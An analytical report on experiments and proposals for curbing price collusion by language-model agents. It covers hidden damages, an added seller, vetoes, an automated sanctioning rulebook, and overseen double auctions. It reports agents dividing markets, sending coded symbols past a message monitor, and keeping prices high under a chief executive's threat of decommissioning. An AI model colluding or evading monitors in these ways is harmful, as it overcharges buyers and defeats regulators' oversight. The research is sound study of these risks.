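A negative bracket counts as zero, and φ cannot exceed 1. The firm loses φ × X, its expected damages. Garra deducts this amount in every period instead of imposing occasional large fines at random, which makes the results less erratic. The agents see only the profit that remains, and nobody tells them about the regulator or its formula.

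The structural intervention adds a third seller, which is not a language model. In each period it picks a price at random between 1.428 and 1.518, a narrow band around the old competitive price, regardless of what the other two charge. Buyers can switch to it.

### What happened to prices

| Intervention | Average price, P1 | Index, P1 | P1 runs above competitive price | Average price, P2 | Index, P2 |
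|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | −0.166 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | −0.044 |
| Hidden damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | −0.091 |
| Added seller (different benchmark) | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | −0.571 |

If both firms charged the average P1 price, the warning would reduce buyers' loss from 23.3 per period to 10.1, and the damages would reduce it to 3.3.

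Under P2, the agents already charged less than the competitive price, and their prices rose slightly with either the warning or the damages. Garra treats a smaller gap between the two instructions as a sign of success, since a few words in a prompt should not determine what buyers pay. But about a quarter of the narrowing under the warning came from higher P2 prices, which would cost buyers about 5 per period. A governor that sends the same warning to every firm might therefore raise prices where agents were competing hard, although a change this small could be due to chance.

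The index for the added seller uses a different scale. A third seller lowers the competitive price, which the two firms would charge if each maximised its own profit, from 1.473 to 1.389. It lowers the price they would charge if they coordinated from 1.925 to 1.563. The gap between these two benchmarks shrinks from 0.452 to 0.174, so a price only 0.064 below the new competitive level gives an index of −0.367. The fall in the agents' price from 1.730 to 1.325 has three parts. The agents lost their earlier premium of 0.257 over the competitive price, the extra seller lowered the competitive price by 0.084, and the agents then went 0.064 below that.

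### How much seven runs can establish

Garra reports a p-value for the difference between prices under P1 and P2 with each intervention in place. This is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. It is 0.01 without a regulator, 0.25 with the warning and 0.48 with the damages. A high p-value from seven runs means the test could not confirm a difference between the instructions, which is far from proof that the difference has gone. The p-values also don't show whether P1 agents charged less with an intervention than without it, which a governor needs to know first.

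Counting the P1 runs above the competitive price gives a rough check. All seven were above it without a regulator and six with the warning, a difference that chance could easily produce. Three were above it with the damages, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 times in 100 even if the damages had no effect. With the added seller, every run ended below even the old competitive price, a contrast that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The count ignores how far prices moved, so it understates the effect of the warning, which cut the average index by more than half. Still, only the added seller has a clear effect on this evidence.

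These results all come from one model in one market, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) concludes that a test with one prompt, one market or one opponent is not enough.

A lower index also doesn't prove that the agents stopped colluding, because prices alone cannot show how they would react to a price cut, as *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out. In Garra's data, without a regulator, a price cut of 0.10 by one P1 agent went with a cut of about 0.017 by the other in the next period. The second cut was about 0.043 with the damages and 0.002 with the added seller. The agents kept following each other under the damages, though at lower prices, and almost stopped once a third seller was present.

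Garra also counted sentences about price wars in the agents' plans. There were 1,610 without a regulator, 503 with the warning, 670 with the damages and 160 with the added seller. But the first total appears to cover all 42 runs of an earlier replication, while the others cover 14 runs each. The averages are about 38, 36, 48 and 11 sentences per run, so only the added seller clearly made such sentences rarer.

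### Why damages can restrain a cartel that a fixed fine does not

The idea for the hidden deduction comes from Harrington's *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (2005), which models a cartel that wants high prices without making its customers suspicious. The risk of detection in each period is lowest when the price stays the same and grows with the size of any price change. If an authority detects the cartel, each member pays a fixed fine plus damages. The damages are the sum of past overcharges, minus an allowance for evidence that has become hard to find.

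The cartel raises its price gradually to avoid attention. As it approaches its long-run price, the price changes become tiny, and charging slightly more barely raises the risk of detection. The expected cost of a fixed fine is then the same at every price, so the fine lowers the cartel's profit without changing which price is most profitable. A cartel that faces only a fixed fine therefore ends up at the monopoly price.

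Damages grow with the overcharge, so every further price rise adds to the bill. The cartel stops where the extra profit from a small price rise equals the extra damages it expects to pay:

extra profit = κ × extra overcharge, where κ = δφγ / [1 − δβ(1 − φ)]

Here φ is the probability of detection when the price is steady, γ is the multiple of the overcharge that the firm must pay, δ is the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's, and β is the share of past damages that an authority can still prove one period later.

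If φ is 5 per cent, γ is 2, δ is 0.95 and β is 0.9 in the test market, κ is about 0.51 and the most profitable joint price falls from 1.925 to about 1.82. A fixed fine with an expected cost of 5 per period would leave that price at 1.925. A fixed fine can still prevent the cartel from forming if its expected cost exceeds the 11.46 per period that each firm gains from charging the monopoly price, because the firms then do better by competing.

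An authority also has to choose the benchmark from which it measures the overcharge. Harrington found that a lower benchmark leads the cartel to charge more, because it increases the damages on each unit sold and the cartel can respond by selling fewer units at a higher price. In the extreme case, where the benchmark equals a constant unit cost, damages are proportional to profit and the cartel returns to the monopoly price. An authority that lowers its benchmark to protect buyers could therefore harm them.

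The result on fixed fines depends on what triggers detection. When Harrington made detection depend only on the price level, the cartel in his model raised its price in one jump and then lowered it. Real cartels in citric acid and graphite electrodes raised their prices over many periods, so he concluded that price changes matter more for detection. If detection also depends on the price level, a fixed fine restrains the price to some extent. Garra's formula relies heavily on the price level, and Garra tested no fixed fine, so the experiment cannot show that damages work better than fines on language models.

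*Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (Harrington, 2004) showed that antitrust laws can even make a cartel more stable and so allow higher prices. If a sudden price cut might attract an investigation, for instance, a member has one more reason not to undercut the others. Garra's formula avoids this particular problem because only price increases raise the probability of detection.

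### What the damages left profitable

Garra chose the constants in the formula by judgement and doesn't claim that they are the best ones. Their effect is easiest to see when both firms hold the same price for a long time. The running total X then settles at 1.5 times the overcharge per period, and each firm's position is as follows:

| Price charged by both firms | Profit before damages | Detection probability | Expected damages | Profit after damages |
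|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 22.3 | 0.02 | 0 | 22.3 |
| 1.65 | 28.9 | 0.17 | 2.0 | 26.9 |
| 1.73 | 31.2 | 0.31 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 33.8 | 0.66 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

The damages make the monopoly price less profitable than the competitive one, but moderate collusion is still more profitable than competition. Two firms that understood the formula and trusted each other would do best at a price of about 1.65, an index of 0.39, where each would keep 4.6 more per period than under competition. Garra's P1 agents averaged 1.508, well below that, so the damages cannot have worked simply by making all collusion unprofitable. They may have made high prices look less profitable while the agents were still experimenting, or the average of seven runs may overstate the effect.

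Runs also differed widely around this average. A pair that stayed at 1.508 would lose only about 0.2 per cent of its profit to damages, but the P1 agents lost 4.7 per cent on average. Some pairs must therefore have charged well above 1.508 or changed their prices sharply, while most ended at or below the competitive price.

### The objection to a secret penalty

Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed the regulator. Most of the matches concerned customers lost to a cheaper rival, or were parts of longer words such as "refine". An agent that hasn't noticed the regulator can only respond to lower profit as it would to weaker demand. It may lower its price, but neither the agent nor anyone who reads its plans learns which conduct the regulator wants to stop.

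If the governor also kept the rule secret from the firm, the firm could not test its software for compliance or contest a mistake. Mistakes are likely because a real governor would have to estimate the competitive price used in the formula and keep the estimate up to date, whereas Garra could calculate it exactly from the simulation's demand and cost. If each firm's unit cost rose from 1 to 1.2, for example, the competitive price would rise from 1.473 to about 1.65. A governor still using the old price would take about 2.0 of the 20.0 that each firm earns per period, although both are competing. A firm that knew the formula could show that its costs had risen, but under a secret rule it would lose a tenth of its profit without knowing why.

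There is a serious argument for keeping part of the method confidential, because firms can use a published formula to find the most profitable price that keeps the risk of detection low. Garra's detection probability stays at 2 per cent until the index passes 0.2, which corresponds to a price of about 1.563. Two firms that held that price would each lose 0.1 per period in damages and still earn 3.5 more than under competition. But an authority can publish its rule while keeping its detection methods confidential. Tax authorities publish the rules for what people owe, but not how they choose whom to audit. A competition authority could likewise publish the definition of an overcharge and the multiple it charges, keep the exact triggers for an investigation confidential, and disclose its calculation to any firm it penalises.

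Garra hid the formula from the agents, so it is unknown whether the deduction would still lower prices under a published rule. A real governor could publish the formula for firms and let them decide what to put in the prompt. The automated institution in *Institutional AI* publishes its sanctions, which gives firms fairer notice but also lets agents plan around them.

### A third seller and prices below the competitive level

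The added seller probably worked so well because it removed most of the gain from collusion. In the original market, full coordination raises each firm's profit by about half. With a third seller pricing at around 1.47, buyers have an alternative, and coordination between the other two raises their profit by only about 12 per cent, from 13.9 to 15.6 each per period. The third seller also can't join the collusion, since it never reacts to their prices.

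A third seller that also runs a language model may have much less effect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that, among language-model agents that gave future profit a high weight, price elevation was 22 per cent with two agents, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found that all three proprietary models they tested still priced above the competitive level in markets with three sellers. Mixing different kinds of agents was more disruptive. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired Q-learning agents with language models, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 periods. A governor that wants to break up coordination should therefore consider how a new seller sets its prices as well as how many sellers there are.

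Garra acknowledges that a price below the competitive level is not necessarily the right goal. In the simulation, the P1 price of 1.325 is well above the unit cost of 1, so no seller loses money on a sale. At that price, buyers gain about 4.7 per period relative to the new competitive price of 1.389, and the three sellers together lose about 5.0. The lower price is therefore better under a consumer-only standard, but the two prices are nearly equivalent in total welfare.

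Real firms also pay rent and wages that don't depend on how much they sell. Each of the two original firms earns about 13.9 per period at a price of 1.389 and 12.4 at 1.325. A firm with fixed costs of 13 per period would survive at the higher price but eventually close at the lower one, leaving buyers with fewer sellers and probably higher prices. The collusion index does not measure whether prices stay too low for a firm to cover its costs, so a governor that adds a seller should watch whether other sellers leave.

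The added seller's advantage over the hidden deduction is that existing firms keep full control of their prices and nobody has to prove they did anything wrong. But someone has to run the new seller and supply real goods. In this market it could fund itself, earning about 10 per period before fixed costs if its unit cost is the same as the others'. In a market that requires a factory or a chain of petrol stations, a governor may have to subsidise it, and private competitors could reasonably object to a rival that does not need to make a profit.

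### Logging, a request to revise and a veto

A governor can also step in before a price takes effect. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, 2026) compared three methods in a repeated market with two sellers: only logging each decision, asking the agent once to revise its price, and vetoing the price. The best method depended on the model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive level, and the request to revise moved DeepSeek-Chat V3 past that level. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it under every method.

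The veto reduced Anto and Vazquez's index of supracompetitive pricing by 0.89, and the request to revise reduced it by 0.46. If those are averages across the models, a governor that relied on them would choose the veto for all of them. It would then veto DeepSeek agents that respond better to a request to revise, and GPT-5.4 mini agents would still overcharge. The results are also a reason not to apply Garra's ranking of interventions to other models, since Garra tested only one.

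Anto and Vazquez attribute the differences to how each model interpreted the rule. DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated the price cap as a target to overshoot, GPT-5.4 mini stayed just under it, and Claude Sonnet 4 treated the resulting price as something it had discovered about the market. These interpretations call for caution because they come from the agents' notes, and both Anto and Vazquez and Lee and Park found that agents' written reasons are not a reliable sign of compliance. GPT-5.4 mini's prices are more informative than its notes. A cap set too high gives both sellers the same figure to aim for, so they no longer need to find a common high price by themselves.

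Logging leaves the firm free to set any price and gives both sides evidence for an appeal. A useful log has to contain more than prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* recommends recording the model version, the prompt, what the agent saw and remembered, the price it recommended and any human override. With those records, an independent reviewer could rerun a disputed decision. Logging doesn't help buyers unless someone acts on the log.

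### When a governor overrides a price

A veto takes the pricing decision away from the firm. The governor has to know the highest acceptable price for each product, which Turner thought courts could not determine. A cap that is too high or too low is costly. If unit costs in the test market rose to 1.5 and the governor kept the cap at the old competitive price of 1.473, each firm would lose money on every sale.

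Amazon's German marketplace shows how such a system works outside a laboratory. Amazon sells goods there alongside other sellers. According to Linklaters' *Amazon's price control scheme prohibited*, Amazon uses statistical models and machine learning to calculate changing price caps. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, explained that Amazon removes an offer if it classes the price as an error. If Amazon considers a price significantly too high or uncompetitive, it keeps the offer out of the Buy Box, a prominent space on the product page, and makes it harder to find in search results. It then asks the seller to adjust the price.

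The Bundeskartellamt objected that these rules were not transparent and interfered with sellers' freedom to set their own prices. It also feared that sellers might have to charge prices below their costs, according to Jones Day's *German competition authority fines Amazon for allegedly influencing prices of third-party sellers* (2026). It prohibited the existing system on 5 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Federal Cartel Office prohibited Amazon from applying price control mechanisms*), but the decision was not yet final when Jones Day described it.

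According to PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third-party seller prices on marketplace*, the authority still lets Amazon use price controls in exceptional cases, particularly against excessive prices that break the law, if it discloses how the controls basically work. Amazon competes with the sellers whose prices it controls, a conflict of interest that a public authority would not have. But sellers cannot plan around a price cap that changes without explanation, whoever sets it.

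## An automated institution that warns, fines and suspends firms

A governor can avoid the secrecy of Amazon's price caps by publishing its rulebook and having software apply it exactly as written. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built such a system for two simulated firms. They compared it with a written ban on collusion and with no governance.

### Two firms that divide two goods

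The firms choose how much to produce, and the market then sets the price. Economists call this Cournot competition and use it to describe commodities such as crude oil and coal. Each firm can make up to 100 units per round, divided between goods A and B as it likes. If the two firms together make Q units of a good, every unit of it sells at

P = 100 − Q/2

Firm 1 makes A for 40 per unit and B for 50. Firm 2 has the opposite costs. In the competitive (Nash) outcome, each firm makes 46.7 units of its cheaper good and 26.7 of the other. Both goods sell at 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round.

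The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Firm 2 could then gain 200 in a single round by making 20 units of A, which would reduce Firm 1's profit by 600. But if Firm 1 responded by making B again and both went back to competing, Firm 2 would earn 356 less in every later round than under the division. The threat of retaliation can therefore keep each firm from making the other's good, much as it keeps prices high in the test market.

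In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) designed this market and found that language-model agents often divide it without exchanging messages. In one run with GPT-4.1, each agent permanently abandoned one good, and consumer surplus fell to about 73 per cent of its competitive level. The agents also divided the market in a run where their costs differed by only 1, so savings on production costs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

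### A published rulebook and a ladder of penalties

The rulebook is a file that lists all the statuses a firm can have, the permitted moves between them, the penalties and the terms of recovery. A digital fingerprint of the file reveals any later change. The companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, points out that a regulator could inspect such a file without access to the firms' own software.

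A detector checks the firms' quantities and market shares in every round. It uses fixed calculations instead of a language model, and looks for four signals:

- **Synchronised moves:** the firms change their output by at least a set percentage in the same direction in one round.
- **Collapsed variance:** the firms' outputs of a good stay close to each other for several rounds.
- **Concentration:** one firm makes most of a good. The measure is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 if two firms share sales equally and 1 if one firm has them all.
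- **Specialisation:** a firm makes much more of one good than of the other. The measure is the standard deviation of its two outputs divided by their average, which is 0 for equal outputs and 1 if the firm makes only one good.

If the detector finds enough evidence, a second program moves the firm up a ladder of sanctions. The first step is a warning with no fine. If the pattern continues, the program fines the firm 35 per cent of the round's profit. Repeat violations raise the rate to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum fine of 200. The last step is suspension, which forces the firm's output to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

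A firm earns a credit after two clean rounds and can use it to lower its fine by one step. To qualify for relief, the firm must operate in a market with a concentration measure of 0.65 or less, meaning neither firm makes more than about 77 per cent of a good. Warnings and suspensions expire automatically. The software records every decision in a log that nobody can edit, so an auditor can replay a case.

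Unlike the agents facing Garra's hidden damages, these agents know they are being monitored. Before each decision they read a notice listing the monitored categories, both firms' current status, any penalties and advice on recovery. One notice from round 25 of a run with GPT-5 Mini listed the firm's penalty rate as 100 per cent and its total fines as 3,028, about two rounds of competitive profit. But the published notices do not include the numerical thresholds, and their list of monitored categories omits collapsed variance.

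### What changed under each regime

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. Each pairing had 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 per regime. The written prohibition banned firms from coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production. It also mentioned possible monitoring, but violations had no consequences.

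The main outcome is a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far concentration and specialisation exceed their levels in the competitive outcome. For example, a run is severe if concentration is more than 80 per cent above its competitive level.

| Outcome | No governance | Written prohibition | Automated institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
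| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with mild collusion (tier 1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Firms' joint profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. If it had made no difference, all six would have moved in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The researchers chose the penalty rates in trial runs, then fixed the rulebook and collected new data, so they did not just select the luckiest runs. But they tuned the rulebook in the same market and with the same measure of collusion as in the final test.

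The prohibition lowered the mean tier in four pairings and raised it in two. With GPT-5 Mini on both sides, the mean tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60, possibly because the text also told each agent to maximise its firm's profit, which was already its main goal, and set no penalty for dividing the market. The effect of such bans also varies among other models. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling a small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion raised its average price in the test market from 1.669 to 1.900 while its profit fell. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4. A governor therefore can't assume that a ban in the prompt will work, or even that it will do no harm.

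The experiment cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, because it had no group of firms that received the notices but paid no fines. The notices advised firms to "diversify across commodities", and the collusion tier measures how little they diversify, so an agent that followed this advice would have received a low tier even if the fines had been zero. The prohibition also banned specialisation and had little effect, which suggests that words alone were not enough. But its text never changed, whereas the notices described the firm's own record and what it should do next.

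Small fines may do little to deter collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a language model acting as a "warden" fined two pricing agents a few per cent of their profit. Their average price fell only from 1.669 to 1.641, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The automated institution's much larger fines may explain its stronger effect, although the two experiments used different models and markets.

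Across the 90 governed runs, the software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for enough rounds in a row. At least one firm received a warning or penalty in 81 of the runs, typically by about round 5. The institution evidently worked more by repeated correction than by deterrence, since a fully effective threat rarely has to be carried out.

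Some of the sanctions may also have been mistaken. At least 34 of the 43 runs that ended in the mild tier included a warning or penalty. An early sanction may have stopped these firms from dividing the market, or the detector may have flagged firms that were competing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false positives rare, but they do not report how many occurred.

### How large a penalty has to be

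The institution's design rests on a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and S is the loss the firm can expect from fines and suspension if it is sanctioned. If collusion brings a firm an extra 300 per round and p is 0.3, the sanction must cost the firm at least 300/0.3, or 1,000.

This comparison is valid if 0.3 is the probability of a sanction in each round. On average, the firm then colludes for about 3.3 rounds before it is caught, and gains 1,000. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define p as the probability of a sanction "within the monitoring window", while Δπ is the gain from a single round. The gain and the probability have to cover the same period. If the window lasts five rounds, the firm gains 1,500 in that time, and the sanction must be at least 5,000. A governor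 that used the single-round gain would set the penalty at 1,000, a fifth of the necessary amount.

In the simulated market, fully dividing the goods earns each firm an extra 356 per round. A fine of 35 per cent of a firm's 1,800 profit is 630, so the governor would have to impose it in at least 56 per cent of rounds to cancel the gain. At the 100 per cent rate, 20 per cent of rounds would be enough. The study does not estimate p or S from its own runs, so it is unknown whether the penalties met the condition.

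Unlike a fixed fine, these fines grow with a firm's profit. But a fine that takes a constant share of profit doesn't change which output the firm prefers, which is the weakness Harrington found in damages measured from unit cost. The incentive to change has to come from the detector, because a firm can avoid the fine by staying below the thresholds. The results for buyers therefore depend on what the thresholds measure.

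### Why a low collusion tier can hide high prices

None of the four signals measures the price or the total output of a good, and neither does the collusion tier. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also report no consumer surplus, although Lin and colleagues did so for the original market. With this demand curve, consumer surplus is Q²/4 for each good, which makes it possible to compare what different arrangements would mean for buyers:

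| Each firm's output (cheaper good / other good) | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Collusion tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 / 26.7 (competitive) | 63.3 | 2,889 | 2,689 | 0 |
| 60 / 0 (full division, monopoly output) | 70.0 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 80 / 5 (strong specialisation, high output) | 57.5 | 2,875 | 3,613 | 4 |
| 35 / 20 (both goods cut by 25 per cent) | 72.5 | 3,175 | 1,513 | 0 |

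The 80/5 pattern is realistic, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that agents in the original experiment often settled near it. A run with this pattern counts as severe collusion, yet buyers pay less than in the competitive outcome and gain 924 per round. Lin and colleagues similarly distinguished dividing the market, which many of their models did, from restricting output at buyers' expense, which only a few did.

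The 35/20 pattern has the opposite problem. Buyers lose 1,176 per round, more than under full division, but the tier is 0 because concentration and specialisation are the same as in the competitive outcome. If the firms reduced their output in small steps, the detector would be no more likely to flag them than if they were competing. Agents that learned to avoid fines might therefore adopt this pattern and keep prices higher without being penalised.

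The published profit figures do not show whether buyers were harmed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a "profit excess" of 26.63 without governance. This figure appears to compare the joint profit of a whole run (79,829) with the competitive profit of a single round (2,889), because dividing the first by the second and subtracting 1 gives 26.63. It therefore probably doesn't mean that the firms earned more than 27 times the competitive profit. The study doesn't state how many rounds its runs lasted. If they lasted 25, the ungoverned firms earned about 11 per cent more than under competition. If they lasted 28 or more, the firms earned less, even though half of the runs counted as severe collusion.

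Joint profit was 13,014 lower under the institution than without governance. Fines probably explain only part of this. Even if each of the 427 fines had taken 1,800, a firm's full profit from a monopoly in one good, the fines would have averaged about 8,500 per run. Buyers may have received some of the rest through lower prices, but the firms may also have spent it making goods that their rival could have made more cheaply. The experiment is good evidence that a published rulebook can change what agents produce, but without the prices we can't tell whether buyers benefited.

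### When the detector flags independent competition

If higher energy prices raised the cost of every unit by 15, two competing firms would both make 10 fewer units of each good, a cut of 21 per cent for the cheaper good and 38 per cent for the other. The detector could classify this as a synchronised move. Costs in the simulation were fixed, so the experiment could not show how often such mistakes would happen. A governor could make fewer such mistakes by checking public cost data and letting firms explain a change before fining them.

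Collapsed variance is a poor signal for a similar reason. If both firms had a cost of 50 for both goods, competition would lead each to make 33.3 units of each good in every round. Their outputs would be identical as long as costs and demand stayed the same.

Specialisation can also be efficient. If each firm made only its cheaper good but total output stayed at the competitive level, buyers would pay the same price and production would cost 533 less per round. The institution would still class this as severe collusion. To qualify for relief, each firm would have to let a higher-cost rival supply at least 23 per cent of its good. Specialisation is still worth watching for, because a firm alone in a market can earn more by cutting its output to 60 units and raising the price to 70. But the harm to buyers comes from the output cut, which a governor could look for directly.

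The advice to diversify also reduces a firm's autonomy more than an ordinary ban on collusion does. A bakery that stops selling coffee because the café next door makes it more cheaply has made a normal business decision. Under a rule like this one, it might have to start selling coffee again to avoid a fine. A rule against cutting total output without a change in costs or demand would leave firms free to choose their products, but it would require better data and bring the governor closer to regulating output.

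Suspension is especially risky when there are only two firms. The remaining firm could maximise its profit by making 55 units of its cheaper good and 45 of the other, at prices of 72.5 and 77.5. Consumer surplus would fall to about 1,263 per round, compared with 1,800 when both firms fully divide the market. While it lasts, the penalty could therefore hurt buyers more than the collusion it punishes. Suspending only the agent would be safer, because the firm could keep trading with a person or simpler software making its decisions.

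### Confessions, new identities and shared blame

The automated institution has to infer collusion from public data, whereas competition authorities often learn about cartels from cartel members. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, a conceptual paper with no new experiments, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) consider how such methods might apply to AI agents. Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess avoids a fine, and those that follow receive smaller reductions. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel.

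An agent could earn immunity for its firm by being the first to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs. This could work well against explicit collusion, where the logs may contain the messages the agents exchanged. It is less useful against tacit collusion, because the agents may have no agreement to disclose. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent can take part in collusion without representing it internally.

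A 2023 proposal by Banerjee does not require a confession. The governor promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if rivals retaliate with cuts of their own. In theory, each seller then rushes to cut its price first, competition returns and the governor never has to pay. But the governor would still have to distinguish retaliation from ordinary price matching.

Rewards for reporting others can also encourage false accusations. In the simulated market, a firm whose rival was suspended could earn up to 3,025 per round instead of the competitive 1,444, giving it a strong motive to report an innocent rival. Idowu and colleagues warn that checking such reports could become very expensive, and that agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. A governor should therefore investigate reports and never penalize a firm on the basis of a report alone.

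Rising penalties also depend on each offender having a stable identity. A developer can copy an agent, retrain it slightly or restart it at almost no cost, and then present it as a new agent with a clean record. Idowu and colleagues say there is no accepted standard for when a modified model becomes a different one. A governor can avoid much of this problem by attaching the record to the firm that uses the agent, as the simulated institution did. On a real marketplace, it would also have to check who owns each seller account, since a firm could otherwise escape its record by opening a new one.

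Working out which firm is responsible can be just as hard. Suppose Firm 2 stops making good A while Firm 1 changes nothing. Concentration in A rises to its maximum. Fining both firms would punish Firm 1 for its rival's decision, and fining only Firm 2 would force it to keep making a good it may have had sound reasons to drop. A reviewer could rerun each agent with the other's behaviour held fixed, to see whether that agent was responding to a threat or to its own costs.

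### Who answers for a wrongful fine

Idowu and colleagues list several parties that might be responsible when agents collude, including the developer of the underlying model, the company that adapted and deployed it, and the platform operator. The agent itself has no legal personality. European guidelines hold the firm responsible for what its agent does, but they do not cover cases where an automated governor fines a firm that did nothing wrong.

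The log in *Institutional AI* would help resolve some disputes, because a reviewer could replay a case and check that the software had applied the rulebook correctly. It would not help a firm that the software had fined for reacting to higher energy prices, if the rulebook called for the fine. A firm can regain good standing through clean rounds, credits or the passage of time, but the rulebook has no procedure for contesting a finding or recovering a fine.

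The body that adopts the rulebook should be responsible for a wrongful fine or suspension, because it chose the thresholds and decided to let software enforce them. It should repay the fine and compensate the firm for profit lost during a suspension. If a programming error caused the mistake, it could then try to recover the money from its software supplier. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the people who run the agents should not control the detection thresholds, and that a human operator should be able to halt the system. If a fine can take a whole round's profit before anyone reviews it, the governor could also hold the money in a separate account until the firm has had time to appeal.

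## Auctions in which selling agents can message one another

The automated institution could judge firms only by what they produced. When agents can message each other, a governor can also read the messages, restrict them or close the channel. The law is clearer too, because agents that agree on prices in messages are colluding explicitly. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) considered such a case after an agent on Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, urged others to form cartels. It concluded that direct communication makes the legal question simpler, and that authorities could hold the people in charge of the agents responsible for failing to build in safeguards, although this would be new.

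### Ten traders in a metals market

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market for heavy metals with five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents. The market was a continuous double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, much as on a stock exchange. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. At the end of each round, the auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. For example, a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 led to a trade at $93.

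Every agent had the goal of maximizing its company's profit, and could see the current bids and asks along with those from the last five rounds. In ten sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. Sellers could not send messages in another ten sessions. The instructions did not suggest what the messages should be about.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. This is a weak benchmark because five identical sellers and five identical buyers can all trade at any price between $80 and $100, so competition alone need not lead to a price of $90. Comparing the conditions with each other is more informative than comparing them with $90.

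The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the price. The last two columns are estimates. Dividing the sellers' total profit by their average profit per trade gives a rough number of trades, which can then be used to calculate the buyers' gain.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, out of 150 possible | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
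| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 | 79 | $980 |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 | 43 | $410 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 | 58 | $800 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 | 23 | $90 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 | 28 | $110 |

Sellers that could exchange messages kept their asks above $90, and the asks moved closer together over the session. Without messages, asks were above $90 only during the first ten rounds or so. A separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the sellers' private reasoning for intent to coordinate, and the scores were higher when sellers could message one another. The scores were very consistent when the model rated the same rounds ten times, but nobody checked them against human judgement.

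The effect on trade prices is less certain, because the two intervals overlap. If the averages are right, messaging did not raise the sellers' profits. The lost trades cost buyers and sellers a combined $730 or so per session, of which buyers bore about $570. The sellers in one session had made no profit by round 10, when one of them called unity "our strongest tool for maximizing profits." Buyers in the test market follow a fixed demand formula, but in these auctions they were agents that could refuse a high price and wait.

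Agrawal and colleagues also compared models, this time with a mix of buyers. GPT-4.1 sellers traded at an average of $91.44, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63, and a group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers at $89.37. The Claude sellers lowered their asks more readily to secure a trade. The mixed group earned the most, at $638, compared with $603 for GPT-4.1 and $536 for Claude, but all these intervals overlap. Both models date from early 2025 and their developers have since replaced them several times, so a governor can learn little about current agents from this ranking.

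### An overseer and a chief executive

The overseer, another language model, read every message between sellers and scored it for collusion from 1 to 4. The sellers knew that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of any seller it found colluding. A score of 4 limited every seller to five characters per message for the rest of the session.

With the overseer, the average price fell to $86.24, below the $90.52 that unmonitored sellers reached and close to the price without messages. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the notice from that of the five-character limit. But the notice alone did not prevent explicit collusion, since the sellers began by openly discussing prices and quickly triggered the limit.

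The limit did not end the collusion either. Some sellers sent "~" or "↓", which the others could read as advice to hold or lower their prices, and one wrote "wait". The limit also applied to all five sellers even if only one had proposed a price, so a seller that had refused to take part lost its means of communication too.

In other sessions, the sellers received a message from their chief executive saying that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission any agent that did not maintain healthy margins. The average price rose to about $96, and adding the overseer made almost no difference. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the sellers put the demands of their own company ahead of the threat from the regulator.

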